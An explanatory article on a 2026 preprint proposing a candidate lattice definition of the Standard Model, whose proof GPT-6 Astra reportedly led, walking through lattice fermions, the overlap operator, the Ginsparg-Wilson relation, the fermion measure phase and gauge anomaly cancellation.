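# A candidate lattice definition of the Standard Model, proved with the help of GPT-6 Astra

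## What was announced, and what the Standard Model had lacked

The Standard Model of particle physics describes the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces: strong, weak and electromagnetic. Most calculations with it start from particles that do not interact and then add the forces as small corrections. The full Standard Model had no accepted nonperturbative definition, meaning one that does not rely on treating the forces this way.

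In the preprint *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, dated 6 October 2026, the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a candidate definition of the Standard Model, including its left-handed particles, on a finite grid of spacetime points. The main theorem gives a consistent rule for integrating over the fields of the matter particles. Earlier work had found such a rule only for simpler theories. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, led the detailed proof.

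Craig heads the particle theory group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and was a visiting scientist at OpenAI when the preprint came out. Peter Woit, who writes a physics blog at Columbia University, noted in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) that the visit was for one year, and considered the result more interesting for fundamental physics than OpenAI's other AI output that week. On 15 November 2026 Craig explained the result to a wider audience in *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the first guest post on OpenAI's science blog. According to Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Craig thinks the result may answer a question open for more than fifty years.

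### What it means to define a quantum field theory

A field assigns a value to every point of spacetime. In a quantum theory the field has no single history, so a prediction is an average over every configuration that the field could take. Physicists call this average the path integral. Each configuration enters with a weight e^(−S), where the action S is a number computed from the configuration by the theory's equations. For a measurable quantity O the prediction is

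⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O e^(−S), with Z = ∫ e^(−S).

This is the Euclidean form of the integral, in which time counts as a fourth direction of space. Lattice calculations use it throughout.

Spacetime has infinitely many points, so the integral runs over infinitely many variables, and ordinary calculus does not define it. Defining a quantum field theory means giving this integral a meaning, which requires a list of variables, an action, and a measure, which sets how much each region of configurations counts in the average.

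Perturbation theory avoids the problem by starting from the theory without forces, where the integral has an exact answer, and expanding the rest in powers of the coupling g, which sets the strength of the force. Physicists know how to calculate each term. In electromagnetism the natural expansion parameter is about 1/137, and a few terms give very accurate results.

Craig gives the proton as an example of where this stops working. Most of its mass comes from the motion and interactions of its quarks and of the gluons, which carry the strong force. The strong coupling is not small at the energies inside a proton, so later terms in the series are no smaller than earlier ones.

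The expansion is incomplete even when the coupling g is weak. Gauge theories, the family that includes the Standard Model, contain effects of the form e^(−1/g²). This function is positive for every nonzero g, but all the coefficients of its power series at g = 0 are zero. The expansion misses these effects no matter how many terms it includes, so it cannot define the theory.

### The lattice

The alternative is to replace continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points. Craig's lattice is four-dimensional, finite and periodic, so a path that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side. A lattice with ten points in each direction has 10,000 points and 40,000 edges between neighbors. If the variables on each edge describe the strong force, each edge has eight real parameters, and the integral over all force fields has 320,000 dimensions. Despite its size, this is an ordinary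 integral, and it is finite because the variable on each edge ranges over a bounded set.

The matter particles, called fermions, need a different kind of variable. Their fields take values in Grassmann numbers, whose product changes sign when two of them are swapped. Integrating over finitely many Grassmann numbers is pure algebra. When the action is quadratic in the fermion fields, as it is here for any fixed force field, the integral is typically the determinant of a matrix.

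For the strong force alone, lattice field theory has worked very well. MIT Physics Annual (2021) described it as the only known approach to the strong force at low energies whose accuracy researchers can improve systematically. Researchers have used it to calculate the proton's mass from first principles.

### Links, plaquettes and gauge invariance

A quark has an internal property called color, described by a vector with three complex components. The choice of axes for this vector is a convention and can differ from point to point, so comparing colors at two points requires a conversion between their axes. On a lattice, the link provides this conversion for neighboring points. It is a group matrix on the edge between them. Craig writes U(x, μ) for the link that starts at point x and runs one step in direction μ. It carries a color vector at the far end, x + μ, back to x. For the strong force,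 the matrices belong to SU(3), the group of 3 × 3 unitary matrices with determinant one. The force field on the lattice consists entirely of these links.

Suppose now that someone rotates the axes at every point x by a matrix g(x) chosen independently at each point. The links change according to

U(x, μ) → g(x) U(x, μ) g(x + μ)⁻¹.

Such a change of axes is called a gauge transformation. Gauge invariance is the requirement that physical results stay the same under all gauge transformations, because the choice of axes is only a convention.

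A single link is thus not a physical quantity, since a rotation of the axes at one end can turn it into any other matrix of the group. Products of links around closed paths carry the physical information. The smallest such product is the plaquette, taken around one square of the grid in directions μ and ν:

U(p) = U(x, μ) U(x + μ, ν) U(x + ν, μ)⁻¹ U(x, ν)⁻¹.

Under a gauge transformation, the matrices at the other three corners cancel and U(p) becomes g(x) U(p) g(x)⁻¹, so its trace and its distance from the identity matrix do not change. In electromagnetism, the simplest example, each link is a complex number e^(iθ), and the plaquette's angle is the sum of two link angles minus the other two. This angle is the lattice version of the field's flux through the square. If the plaquette equals the identity, no field passes through it.

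### Handedness, and one generation of matter

A massless fermion is left-handed if its spin points against its direction of motion and right-handed if its spin points along it. The strong force acts equally on both kinds, because left- and right-handed quarks have the same color charge. The weak force acts on left-handed electrons and quarks but not on right-handed ones. A theory in which the two kinds carry different charges is called a chiral gauge theory.

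The antiparticle of a right-handed particle is left-handed, so physicists can describe all the matter of the Standard Model with only left-handed fields. One generation, consisting of the up and down quarks, the electron and its neutrino, then has fifteen fields. Three charges specify each field: its color, its behavior under the weak force, and its hypercharge Y, which together with the weak charge determines the electric charge. Craig uses the integer y = 6Y to avoid fractions.

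| Left-handed fields | (color, weak) | y = 6Y | Number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up antiquark | (3-bar, 1) | −4 | 3 |
| Up and down quarks | (3, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| Positron | (1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Down antiquark | (3-bar, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Neutrino and electron | (1, 2) | −3 | 2 |

In the second column, 3 stands for a color triplet, 3-bar for the opposite charge, and 1 for no charge of that type. A 2 in the weak position marks a pair of fields that the weak force turns into each other. The electric charge is y/6 for a field without weak charge, and y/6 ± 1/2 for the two members of a pair. For the up quark this gives 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. A generation may also include a right-handed neutrino, but it has none of these charges and does not affect the problem Craig set out to solve.

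The table also shows why the strong force is the easier case. For color alone, the quark pair supplies two triplets and the antiquarks supply two anti-triplets, so every charge has its opposite. Physicists call such a theory vectorlike. The charges no longer match when the weak charge and hypercharge are included, because the quark pair (3, 2) with y = 1 would need a partner (3-bar, 2) with y = −1, and the table has none.

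The most natural way to place a left-handed fermion on a lattice also produces an unwanted right-handed one with the same charges. In a theory of the strong force, the extra particle is only a nuisance, because right-handed quarks with the same color belong in the theory anyway. In the Standard Model, it would be a right-handed particle with a weak charge, which does not exist in nature. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, writes that the lattice framework is very satisfactory for force fields alone and considerably more difficult to extend to vectorlike theories with fermions (such as the theory of the strong force), and that chiral fermions had been notoriously hard to fit into it.

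The problem was still open in May 2026, when Seifnashri (2026) listed two obstacles in *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories*, a talk at an MIT workshop. One was the theorem that implies the unwanted partners. The other was the gauge anomaly, a failure of gauge invariance that chiral fermions can cause and that must cancel across all of them. The Standard Model's anomalies do cancel, so Seifnashri judged a lattice version of it hard but not impossible. The talk's new results concerned much simpler theories, with one dimension of space and one of time.

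### What Craig proves

By 2026 lattice theorists could keep the left-handed fermions and discard the unwanted partners, but they lacked the matching measure, the rule for integrating over the fermion fields. In a chiral theory the allowed fermion fields depend on the links, and the measure contains a phase, a complex number of size one, that theorists must choose for every configuration of the links. An arbitrary choice breaks gauge invariance or makes distant parts of the lattice influence each other. For the full Standard Model, theorists had lacked a correct way to choose the phase for more than 25 years.

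The lattice path integral has the form

Z = ∫ dU e^(−S(U)) Z_F(U),

where dU stands for integration over all the links, S(U) is the action of the force field, and Z_F(U) is the outcome of the fermion integral with the links held fixed. Craig's theorem concerns the measure inside Z_F(U). It establishes that a measure with the following properties exists:

- The measure is smooth, which means that its phase varies without jumps as the links change.
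- It is local. The current that describes how the phase responds to a change in one link depends on another link at distance d by at most a constant times e^(−λd), with the same positive λ for lattices of every size.
- It is gauge-invariant. A rotation of the internal axes at any or all of the points leaves the fermion integral unchanged.

The proof does not assume that the forces are weak. Craig proves the result for a larger group, SU(5), and then restricts it to the Standard Model's forces. Under SU(5), the fifteen fields in the table fall into two multiplets. The up antiquark, the quark pair and the positron form a multiplet of ten, and the down antiquark and the neutrino-electron pair form a multiplet of five. Three copies of the measure give the three generations found in nature.

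The theorem covers only admissible fields, those in which every plaquette U(p) lies within a fixed distance ε of the identity, ‖1 − U(p)‖ < ε. Configurations that violate this bound are excluded from the integral. Individual links may still be far from the identity. A single positive ε works for all lattice sizes, and Craig leaves its best numerical value to later work.

Witten gives the usual reason for thinking this omission is harmless, though it sounds large. A typical plaquette differs from the identity by an amount of the order of the coupling at the scale of the lattice spacing. In a theory with asymptotic freedom, the coupling shrinks at short distances, so typical plaquettes fall well inside the bound on a fine enough lattice. This is an expectation about the limit of fine lattices, and Craig's theorem does not depend on it. The expectation applies to the strong and weak forces,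 which have asymptotic freedom, but not to hypercharge, whose coupling grows at short distances.

The theorem also leaves one constant phase undetermined in each separate region of admissible fields. Two regions are separate if no continuous path within the bound connects them. Craig expects physical requirements such as symmetry to constrain these phases.

### Why "candidate"

The measure gives the fermion integral a definite value on every finite lattice, up to those constant phases. Witten therefore regards Craig's construction as a lattice regularization of chiral gauge theories, including the Standard Model. A regularization is a version of a theory with finitely many variables, used in place of the continuous one.

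A definition of the Standard Model needs more than that, so Craig calls the lattice theory a "candidate nonperturbative lattice definition". Craig has not shown that it satisfies reflection positivity, the property that guarantees a quantum theory with non-negative probabilities. It is also unknown whether an interacting theory in continuous spacetime emerges as the lattice spacing goes to zero. Newsroom America reports that in the guest post, Craig called the construction "much more a beginning than an end" and left it to experts to decide through discussion whether the prescription has all the properties it should.

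## How left-handed fermions are put on a lattice

The unwanted right-handed partners come from the way a lattice handles derivatives. The Dirac equation, which governs fermions, contains first derivatives of the field. On a lattice with spacing a, the natural replacement for a derivative is the difference between the values at the two neighboring points:

[ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a)] / 2a.

In continuous space, the derivative multiplies a wave e^(ipx) of momentum p by ip. The lattice difference multiplies it by i sin(ap)/a. The two factors are nearly equal for small p, because sin(ap) is then close to ap. Lattice momenta run only from −π/a to π/a, because adding 2π/a to p leaves the wave unchanged at every lattice point. At the end of this range, p = π/a, the lattice factor returns to zero, while the continuum factor is iπ/a.

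### Sixteen particles instead of one

A wave with p = π/a has the values +1, −1, +1, −1 at successive points. It varies as fast as any lattice wave can, but the difference formula subtracts the values on either side of a point, which are equal, so the result is zero. A momentum at which the derivative term vanishes corresponds to a massless particle, so the lattice has a second particle at p = π/a. In four dimensions, each of the four momentum components can be 0 or π/a, which gives 2⁴ = 16 particles. Lattice theorists call the fifteen extra ones doublers.

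Half of the sixteen fermions have the wrong handedness. When a momentum component is p = π/a + q with q small, sin(ap)/a is approximately −q, so its slope has the opposite sign to the slope near p = 0. Each component with a reversed slope flips the particle's handedness. The handedness is therefore unchanged at the 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 corners of momentum space with zero, two or four reversed components, and flipped at the 4 + 4 = 8 corners with one or three. *Berry's phase and chiral anomalies* (2022) derives the same count of eight left-handed and eight right-handed fermions from the symmetries of the lattice action.

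The lecture notes *Chiral Symmetry and Lattice Fermions* (2009) trace the doublers to anomalies closely related to the gauge anomaly. In one space dimension, an electric field pushes every particle toward higher momentum. It lifts right-moving particles out of an infinite reservoir of filled negative-energy states, so their number grows even though the equations seem to conserve it. A finite lattice has no infinite reservoir, so any particle number that its action conserves stays constant. The right-movers gained near p = 0 must therefore be matched by left-movers lost near p = π/a. A better difference formula cannot remove the doublers as long as the lattice keeps this conservation law.

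### The Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem

An exact statement of the obstacle requires the Dirac operator D. The fermion part of the action is the sum of ψ̄Dψ over all lattice points, where ψ is the fermion field, with four spin components at each point, and ψ̄ is an independent field for the antifermions. In continuous spacetime, D multiplies a wave of momentum p by iγ_μp_μ, summed over the four directions μ. The γ_μ are 4 × 4 matrices that square to one, and swapping the order of two different ones changes the sign of their product.

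The product of the four gamma matrices, γ5, equals −1 on left-handed fields and +1 on right-handed ones. It anticommutes with the continuum Dirac operator, γ5D + Dγ5 = 0, so the action splits into a left-handed and a right-handed part. Rotating the phases of the left-handed and right-handed fields separately then leaves the action unchanged, a property called chiral symmetry.

Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that a lattice cannot reproduce all of this. In the simple version given by Lüscher, in *Exact chiral symmetry on the lattice and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation*, the theorem concerns a fermion without forces on a lattice that looks the same from every point. No operator D has all four of these properties:

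- Locality: D is an analytic, periodic function of momentum, so the coupling between distant points falls off exponentially.
- Correct long-distance behavior: D equals iγ_μp_μ for momenta far below π/a, up to terms of order ap².
- No doublers: D is invertible at every momentum except p = 0.
- Chirality: γ5D + Dγ5 = 0.

In one dimension, doublers appear because a continuous periodic function that rises through zero at p = 0 must fall through zero again before the period ends, and this second zero is the doubler.

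Each attempt to put a fermion on a lattice lacks one of the four properties. The simple difference formula has doublers. The SLAC derivative avoids them by using iγ_μp_μ up to the edge of the momentum range, where it jumps. The jump makes the derivative nonlocal, and *Chiral Symmetry and Lattice Fermions* points out that it also makes the fermion's coupling to photons infinite at the edge.

### Wilson's remedy and its cost

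Kenneth Wilson, who founded lattice gauge theory, gave up chirality. The Wilson operator is

D_W = (i/a) Σ γ_μ sin(ap_μ) + (1/a) Σ [1 − cos(ap_μ)].

The added cosine term vanishes at p = 0 and contributes 2/a for every momentum component equal to π/a. At a corner with n such components, D_W = 2n/a. The term acts as a mass, so the doublers have masses between 2/a and 8/a. These masses grow without limit as the lattice becomes finer, so the doublers decouple.

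The cosine term does not anticommute with γ5, so it mixes left- and right-handed fields. For the strong force this is an inconvenience. Niedermayer's *Exact chiral symmetry, topological charge and related topics* lists errors proportional to the lattice spacing, mixing between quantities that chiral symmetry would keep separate, and a quark mass that has to be tuned by hand. On three lattices discussed by Hernández, Jansen and Lüscher in *Locality properties of Neuberger's lattice Dirac operator*, a massless quark required an input mass between −0.68/a and −0.82/a instead of zero.

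The cosine term cannot be used for the weak force, because it would couple a left-handed electron, which has weak charge, to a right-handed one, which has none, and this violates gauge invariance. Restricting the theory to left-handed fields in the usual way also removes the cosine term from the action, so the doublers become massless again, as Lüscher explains in *Chiral gauge theories revisited*.

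### The overlap operator

Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way out in the 1990s, building on David Kaplan's idea of trapping chiral fermions on a wall in a fifth dimension. In Neuberger's later form, the extra dimension has disappeared. The starting point is the Hermitian Wilson operator

H = γ5(aD_W − 1).

Its eigenvalues are real. The operator sign H has the same eigenvectors, but with +1 in place of every positive eigenvalue and −1 in place of every negative one. As a formula, sign H = H/√(H²). The overlap operator is

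D = (1/a)(1 + γ5 sign H).

Without forces, at a corner of momentum space with n components equal to π/a and the rest equal to 0, aD_W is 2n and H is (2n − 1)γ5. For n = 0, H is −γ5, so sign H = −γ5 and D = (1/a)(1 − γ5²) = 0. For every other n, 2n − 1 is positive, so sign H = γ5 and D = 2/a.

| n | Number of corners | aD_W | H | sign H | aD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −γ5 | −γ5 | 0 |
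| 1 | 4 | 2 | γ5 | γ5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3γ5 | γ5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5γ5 | γ5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 7γ5 | γ5 | 2 |

One massless particle remains, and all fifteen doublers have D = 2/a. Subtracting 1 in H separates the massless particle from the doublers. Any number between 0 and 2 would also work, as Niedermayer notes. A negative number leaves no massless particle, and a number above 2 makes some doublers massless again. With 3, for example, the four corners with n = 1 would be massless as well as the one at n = 0.

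Away from the corners, the square of H without forces is

H² = 1 + (a⁴/2) Σ p̂_μ² p̂_ν², with p̂_μ = (2/a) sin(ap_μ/2),

where the sum runs over the six pairs of different directions. For small momenta H² is very close to 1, so sign H is close to H itself. Then D is close to (1/a)(1 + γ5H) = D_W, which has the correct long-distance behavior. D also has no zeros between the corners, because it can vanish only where all the sines in D_W do.

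The square root in sign H couples every lattice point to every other, but sign H still counts as local because the couplings fall off exponentially with distance. For fermions without forces, Niedermayer gives a decay rate of 0.693 per lattice step, so the bound on the coupling halves with each step.

### A modified chiral symmetry

The overlap operator thus has three of the four properties in the theorem. It lacks the fourth, since it does not anticommute with γ5. Because (sign H)² = 1, multiplying out the definition of D gives instead

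γ5D + Dγ5 = aDγ5D.

Paul Ginsparg and Kenneth Wilson proposed this relation in 1982 as the mildest possible violation of chirality. According to Niedermayer, nobody knew a solution that included the strong force, and physicists practically forgot their paper for fifteen years.

The right-hand side is proportional to a, so ordinary chirality returns as the lattice spacing goes to zero. The violation is also confined in space. Multiplying the relation by D⁻¹ from both sides gives

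γ5D⁻¹ + D⁻¹γ5 = aγ5.

D⁻¹ describes how a fermion travels from one point to another. The right-hand side connects each point only to itself, so between different points the fermion travels exactly as chiral symmetry requires.

In 1998 Lüscher showed that the relation implies much more, an exact symmetry of the lattice action at any spacing. In the form that Craig uses, it involves a modified chirality operator

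γ̂5 = γ5(1 − aD).

A small rotation by an angle α changes ψ by iαγ̂5ψ and ψ̄ by iαψ̄γ5. The action then changes by iα times ψ̄(γ5D + Dγ5 − aDγ5D)ψ, which is zero. This symmetry doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that chiral symmetry on the lattice means D anticommutes with γ5. Lüscher's symmetry uses a different condition, which agrees with the usual one only at distances much longer than the lattice spacing.

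Substituting the definition of D gives γ̂5 = −sign H. This operator squares to one, like γ5, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and it divides the fermion fields into two separate sets. The chiral projectors select the left-handed fields:

P̂₋ = (1 − γ̂5)/2 for ψ, and P₊ = (1 + γ5)/2 for ψ̄.

A chiral theory contains only fields with P̂₋ψ = ψ and ψ̄P₊ = ψ̄. The plus sign in P₊ is the usual convention for the antifermion field ψ̄ that accompanies a left-handed ψ. Because DP̂₋ = P₊D, these two conditions separate the left-handed part of the action from the rest. ψ and ψ̄ can be treated differently because they are independent variables in a Euclidean path integral.

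At p = 0, where D = 0, γ̂5 is the ordinary γ5, so "left-handed" has its usual meaning for the massless particle. At the doubler corners, aD = 2 and γ̂5 = −γ5, so the meaning is reversed. This reversal is harmless because the doublers are heavy, and it allows the projection to keep them heavy, which Wilson's operator with the ordinary projectors could not do.

### Why the sign needs a gap

The forces enter through the links U. Wherever the Wilson operator compares the fermion field at neighboring points, the link between them first converts the color axes. D_W, H, D and P̂₋ therefore all depend on U, and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation still holds.

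However, sign H is undefined if H has a zero eigenvalue. If a small change of the links moves one eigenvalue of H from −0.001 to +0.001, the corresponding eigenvalue of sign H jumps from −1 to +1, so D jumps too, and the set of left-handed fields gains a dimension. For D and P̂₋ to vary smoothly, H needs a spectral gap, meaning that all its eigenvalues stay at least a fixed distance from zero.

The admissibility bound supplies the gap. Without forces H² is never less than 1, as the formula above shows. With forces, a step in direction μ followed by a step in direction ν no longer has the same effect as the two steps in the opposite order. The results differ by a unitary matrix times 1 − U(p), where U(p) is the plaquette around that square, so the size of the difference is at most ε. Hernández and colleagues expanded H² and collected all such differences. There are twelve ordered pairs of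 directions, each pair contributes at most 10ε, and the sum has a factor of 1/4 in front. The result is

H² ≥ 1 − 30ε.

For ε below 1/30, every eigenvalue of H is therefore at least √(1 − 30ε) away from zero, whatever the size of the lattice. With ε = 1/60, this bound is about 0.71.

Here U(p) is the matrix that acts on the fermions. For the fifteen fields of one generation in Craig's SU(5) theory, this matrix differs from the identity by at most twice as much as the SU(5) plaquette does. This argument therefore requires a bound below 1/60 on the SU(5) plaquettes. A bound of 1/120, for example, guarantees the gap of 0.71.

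The gap also guarantees locality. Hernández and colleagues wrote 1/√(H²) as a series of polynomials in H². Since H connects only neighboring points, the polynomial of degree k connects points at most 2k steps apart. Because of the gap, the terms shrink by a constant factor each time k increases by one, so the coupling between points falls off exponentially with distance, at the same rate for all admissible fields.

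These bounds are very cautious. In simulations of the strong force on one of the finer lattices, the measured decay rate was 0.4 per lattice spacing, while the theoretical estimate was 0.03. On coarser lattices the team found eigenvalues of H² very close to zero, yet the couplings in D still fell off exponentially. Typical fields in such simulations violate the bound of 1/30. Enforcing it would require lattices with an astronomical number of points, so Niedermayer considered the restriction to be only of theoretical interest. This matters for anyone who wants to compute with the result, but it is not an objection to an existence proof such as Craig's.

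### Zero modes survive the gap

D can have zero eigenvalues even when H has a gap, and it must be able to, because a massless particle requires them. For example, for the fermion without forces at p = 0, H equals −γ5, whose eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Neither is near zero, but D is zero.

In general, D vanishes on a field when applying sign H gives minus the result of applying γ5. Both operators have only the eigenvalues +1 and −1, but their eigenvectors usually differ, so the product γ5 sign H can have any complex number of size one as an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of aD therefore lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at 1, and this circle passes through 0 and 2. Changing the links can move eigenvalues of aD along the circle and through zero while H keeps its gap.

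Fermion fields ψ with Dψ = 0 are called zero modes, and they can be left- or right-handed. The index of D is the number of left-handed zero modes minus the number of right-handed ones. It equals half the trace of sign H, which is half of the number of positive eigenvalues of H minus the number of negative ones. The index can change only if an eigenvalue of H crosses zero, which the gap prevents. Admissible gauge fields with different indices therefore lie in separate regions that no admissible path connects.

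Witten recalls that Lüscher first introduced the admissibility bound to make the number of instantons well defined on a lattice. Instantons are localized twists in a continuous gauge field, and their total number is an integer. The bound prevents an instanton on the lattice from shrinking until it fits between the points and disappears.

The index also explains how the anomaly arises even though the lattice action has an exact symmetry. In a theory of the strong force, Lüscher's rotation leaves the action unchanged but multiplies the fermion measure by a factor that depends on the index. The corresponding conservation law therefore fails by the same amount as in continuous spacetime.

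### The allowed fields move

Since P̂₋ = (1 + sign H)/2, the left-handed fermion fields are the linear combinations of eigenvectors of H with positive eigenvalues. On a lattice with ten points in each direction, the fifteen fields of one generation have 4 × 15 × 10,000 = 600,000 components. The space of left-handed fields has 300,000 dimensions when the index is zero, and otherwise its dimension differs from 300,000 by the index. The space of antifermion fields always has 300,000 dimensions.

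The gap keeps the dimension of the space of left-handed fermion fields constant within each region of admissible fields, but the space itself turns inside the 600,000 dimensions whenever the links change. Similarly, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, −cos θ) has eigenvalues +1 and −1 for every angle θ, so its gap is constant, but its eigenvector for +1, (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)), turns as θ grows. The antifermion space stays fixed because P₊ contains only γ5.

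This motion doesn't matter for the strong force, because the theory contains both left- and right-handed quarks. The two moving spaces together always make up the whole space of fields, so one set of integration variables works for all values of the links. With left-handed fields alone, no fixed set works, because the integral over ψ is an integral over its coefficients in some basis of the allowed space, and that basis has to change with the links. Two equally good bases can give measures that differ by a phase, and neither the overlap operator nor the chiral projectors determine which phase is right.

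## The undetermined phase of the fermion measure

Let v₁(U), ..., v_N(U) be an orthonormal basis of the space of left-handed fermion fields for given links U, where N is the dimension of the space. Every allowed field is then a sum

ψ(x) = Σ_k v_k(x; U) c_k.

The Grassmann coefficients c_k are the integration variables, so the obvious measure is the product dc₁ dc₂ ... dc_N. The antifermion field ψ̄ has a fixed basis v̄_l with coefficients c̄_l.

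### What chirality leaves open

The chirality condition P̂₋ψ = ψ fixes the space but not its basis. In a second orthonormal basis the coefficients are c̃ = Qc, where Q is a unitary N × N matrix, and the measure becomes

dc̃₁ ... dc̃_N = (det Q)⁻¹ dc₁ ... dc_N.

The determinant is inverted because Grassmann integration requires ∫ dc c = 1, so doubling c must halve dc. The determinant of a unitary matrix has absolute value one, so the two measures differ only by a phase. This phase is very sensitive to the basis. With N = 300,000, as on the lattice with ten points in each direction, rotating the phase of every basis vector by 0.0006 degrees rotates the phase of the measure by 180 degrees, which reverses the measure's sign.

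Craig writes the choice as an explicit factor:

D[ψ] D[ψ̄] = e^(iφ(U)) Π dc_k Π dc̄_l.

The angle φ(U) is real, and adding 2π to it changes nothing. If the basis changes, φ(U) has to change with it so that the formula still describes the same measure. With the links held fixed, the fermion integral is

Z_F(U) = e^(iφ(U)) det M(U), with M_lk = Σ_x v̄_l(x) (Dv_k)(x).

The entries of M are the matrix elements of the overlap operator D between the two bases. The absolute value of det M is the same for every choice of orthonormal bases, so only the phase of Z_F is undetermined. Witten notes that in continuous spacetime, also, any standard regularization gives the absolute value of the fermion determinant, but the phase is subtle.

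M is square only if the index is zero. Otherwise it has no determinant, and the fermion integral vanishes unless the measured quantity contains enough extra factors of ψ or ψ̄ to make up the difference. Lüscher's *Abelian chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* connects these cases with processes that change the number of fermions, which are characteristic of chiral gauge theories. The measure also needs a consistent phase when the index is nonzero.

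A phase that was the same for every link configuration U would drop out of the prediction ⟨O⟩, because it would multiply both the integral of O e^(−S) and the normalization Z. A phase that varies with U affects how the contributions of different configurations add. For example, two contributions of equal weight reinforce each other if their phases agree and cancel if their phases differ by half a turn.

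In a vectorlike theory, each field has a partner of opposite charge. Lüscher chooses the partner's basis to be the complex conjugate of the field's own basis, up to a fixed matrix. A phase change in one basis then cancels the phase change in the other, and the fermion integral is |det M|², where M now covers only one field from each pair.

### The measure term and its current

Martin Lüscher's strategy was to specify how the phase of the measure responds to a change of the links, instead of choosing φ(U) directly. Let every link change slightly by δ_η U(x, μ) = η_μ(x) U(x, μ). Here η_μ(x) is a small matrix, which for SU(5) has 24 real components η^a_μ(x), and δ_η stands for the resulting change of any quantity. The measure term is

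𝔏_η = i Σ_k (v_k, δ_η v_k) − δ_η φ,

where the brackets denote the inner product of two fields. The first part records how the basis vectors rotate within the allowed space as that space moves, and the second records the change of the explicit phase. Each part depends on the basis, but their sum does not. It is a real number that belongs to the measure itself.

The measure term is linear in η, so it has the form

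𝔏_η = Σ η^a_μ(x) j^a_μ(x; U),

summed over all points x, directions μ and components a. The coefficients j^a_μ(x; U) make up the measure current. On the lattice with 40,000 links the current has 960,000 components, and each of them is a function of the whole link configuration.

When D has no zero modes, the fermion integral responds to a change of the links according to

δ_η log Z_F = Tr{(δ_η D) P̂₋ D⁻¹ P₊} − i𝔏_η.

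The first term comes from the change in the Dirac operator, and only the second depends on the choice of measure.

The current determines the measure up to a phase that stays constant as the links change, and it is much simpler than a basis of 300,000 vectors for every link configuration. Lüscher's approach in *Weyl fermions on the lattice and the non-abelian gauge anomaly* is to find a suitable current first and then recover the measure from it. This works if the current satisfies several conditions.

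### Smoothness and locality

The current has to vary smoothly with the links. In a quantum theory, the equations of motion for the force field hold as averages. They follow from the fact that shifting the integration variables U slightly leaves the total integral unchanged, and in the simplest case they read

⟨δ_η S + Σ_x ψ̄(x)(δ_η D)ψ(x) + i𝔏_η⟩ = 0.

The first term is the change in the force field's own action. The second contains the fermion current, which is a source of the field, as electric currents are in Maxwell's equations. The measure current is an additional source. If the phase jumped at some configuration, it would have no derivative there and this derivation would fail.

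The current must also be local. Craig splits the current at each link into terms, where the term with radius r depends only on links at most r steps away. For some positive λ, the sum of the sizes of these terms, each multiplied by e^(λr), must stay below a fixed constant. A link at distance d affects only the terms with r ≥ d, so its influence is at most a constant times e^(−λd). Craig requires similar bounds, with the same λ, for derivatives of every order, which describe how the current responds to changes in several links at once.

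Without locality, the field equation above would tie the force field at one point directly to links far away. Losing locality would also undermine the continuum limit. Physicists expect lattice theories that differ only in small-scale details to have the same limit, a property called universality, but Lüscher states in *Chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* that this property depends on locality.

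Locality rules out choosing φ(U) so that Z_F is always positive, even though this choice is gauge-invariant because |det M| is. The measure term would have to cancel the imaginary part of Tr{(δ_η D) P̂₋ D⁻¹ P₊}, which contains D⁻¹. For a massless fermion, D⁻¹ falls off only as a power of distance, so the current would generally depend on distant links much more strongly than an exponential bound allows. The phase would also be undefined wherever det M vanishes. In addition, |det M| is the same for a set of left-handed fermions and for the set with all charges reversed, so the fermion integral would lose the distinction between left and right that a chiral theory should have.

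### Gauge invariance and the lattice anomaly

A rotation of the color axes must leave the measure unchanged, and this places two demands on the current. The first is gauge covariance. The current at a link starting at x is a matrix that refers to the axes at x, so it has to turn with them:

j_μ(x; U^g) = g(x) j_μ(x; U) g(x)⁻¹,

where U^g is the link configuration after the gauge transformation g. If the current did not turn with the axes, the measure would respond differently to the same physical change of the field depending on how someone had drawn the axes.

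The second demand concerns changes of the links that are themselves gauge transformations. Let the axes at each point x turn by a small amount ω(x), with 24 components ω^a(x). Both terms in δ_η log Z_F contribute, and the result is

δ log Z_F = i Σ ω^a(x) [𝒜^a(x) − (∇*·j)^a(x)],

summed over points and components. The quantity

𝒜^a(x) = (i/2) tr{γ5 R(T^a) D(x, x)}

is the lattice gauge anomaly, with the lattice spacing set to one. T^a is one of the 24 basic rotations of SU(5), R(T^a) is its action on the fifteen fermion fields, and D(x, x) is the block of the overlap operator that connects the point x to itself. With four spin components for each of the fifteen fields, this block is a 60 × 60 matrix.

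The other quantity, ∇*·j, is the divergence of the measure current. It adds up the current on the four links that start at x and subtracts the current on the four links that end there, after expressing the latter in the color axes at x. Since ω is arbitrary, Z_F is gauge-invariant only if

(∇*·j)^a(x) = 𝒜^a(x)

at every point and for every component. The anomaly on the right is a fixed function of the links, so this is an equation for the current.

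Lüscher's expansion for smooth fields shows that the lattice anomaly 𝒜 approaches the continuum anomaly as the lattice spacing a shrinks. The continuum anomaly is the square of the field strength multiplied by a number that depends only on the fermions' charges. For the 10 + 5-bar this number is zero, because the two multiplets contribute equal and opposite amounts. The rest of 𝒜 vanishes at least in proportion to a, so it is generally not zero on an actual lattice, and the divergence of the measure current has to remove it exactly.

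A theory with a single charge, like electromagnetism, shows why no current can do this unless the continuum anomaly cancels. On a periodic lattice every link that starts at one point ends at another, so the divergence adds up to zero over all points. The anomaly must then add up to zero as well. Its total is, up to a sign, the sum over all fermions of the charge e times the index of D for that fermion. The index is proportional to the square of the field, and hence to e². The total vanishes for every admissible field only if the sum of e³ over all left-handed fermions is zero. The hypercharges of one Standard Model generation satisfy this condition:

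3(−4)³ + 6(1)³ + 6³ + 3(2)³ + 2(−3)³ = −192 + 6 + 216 + 24 − 54 = 0.

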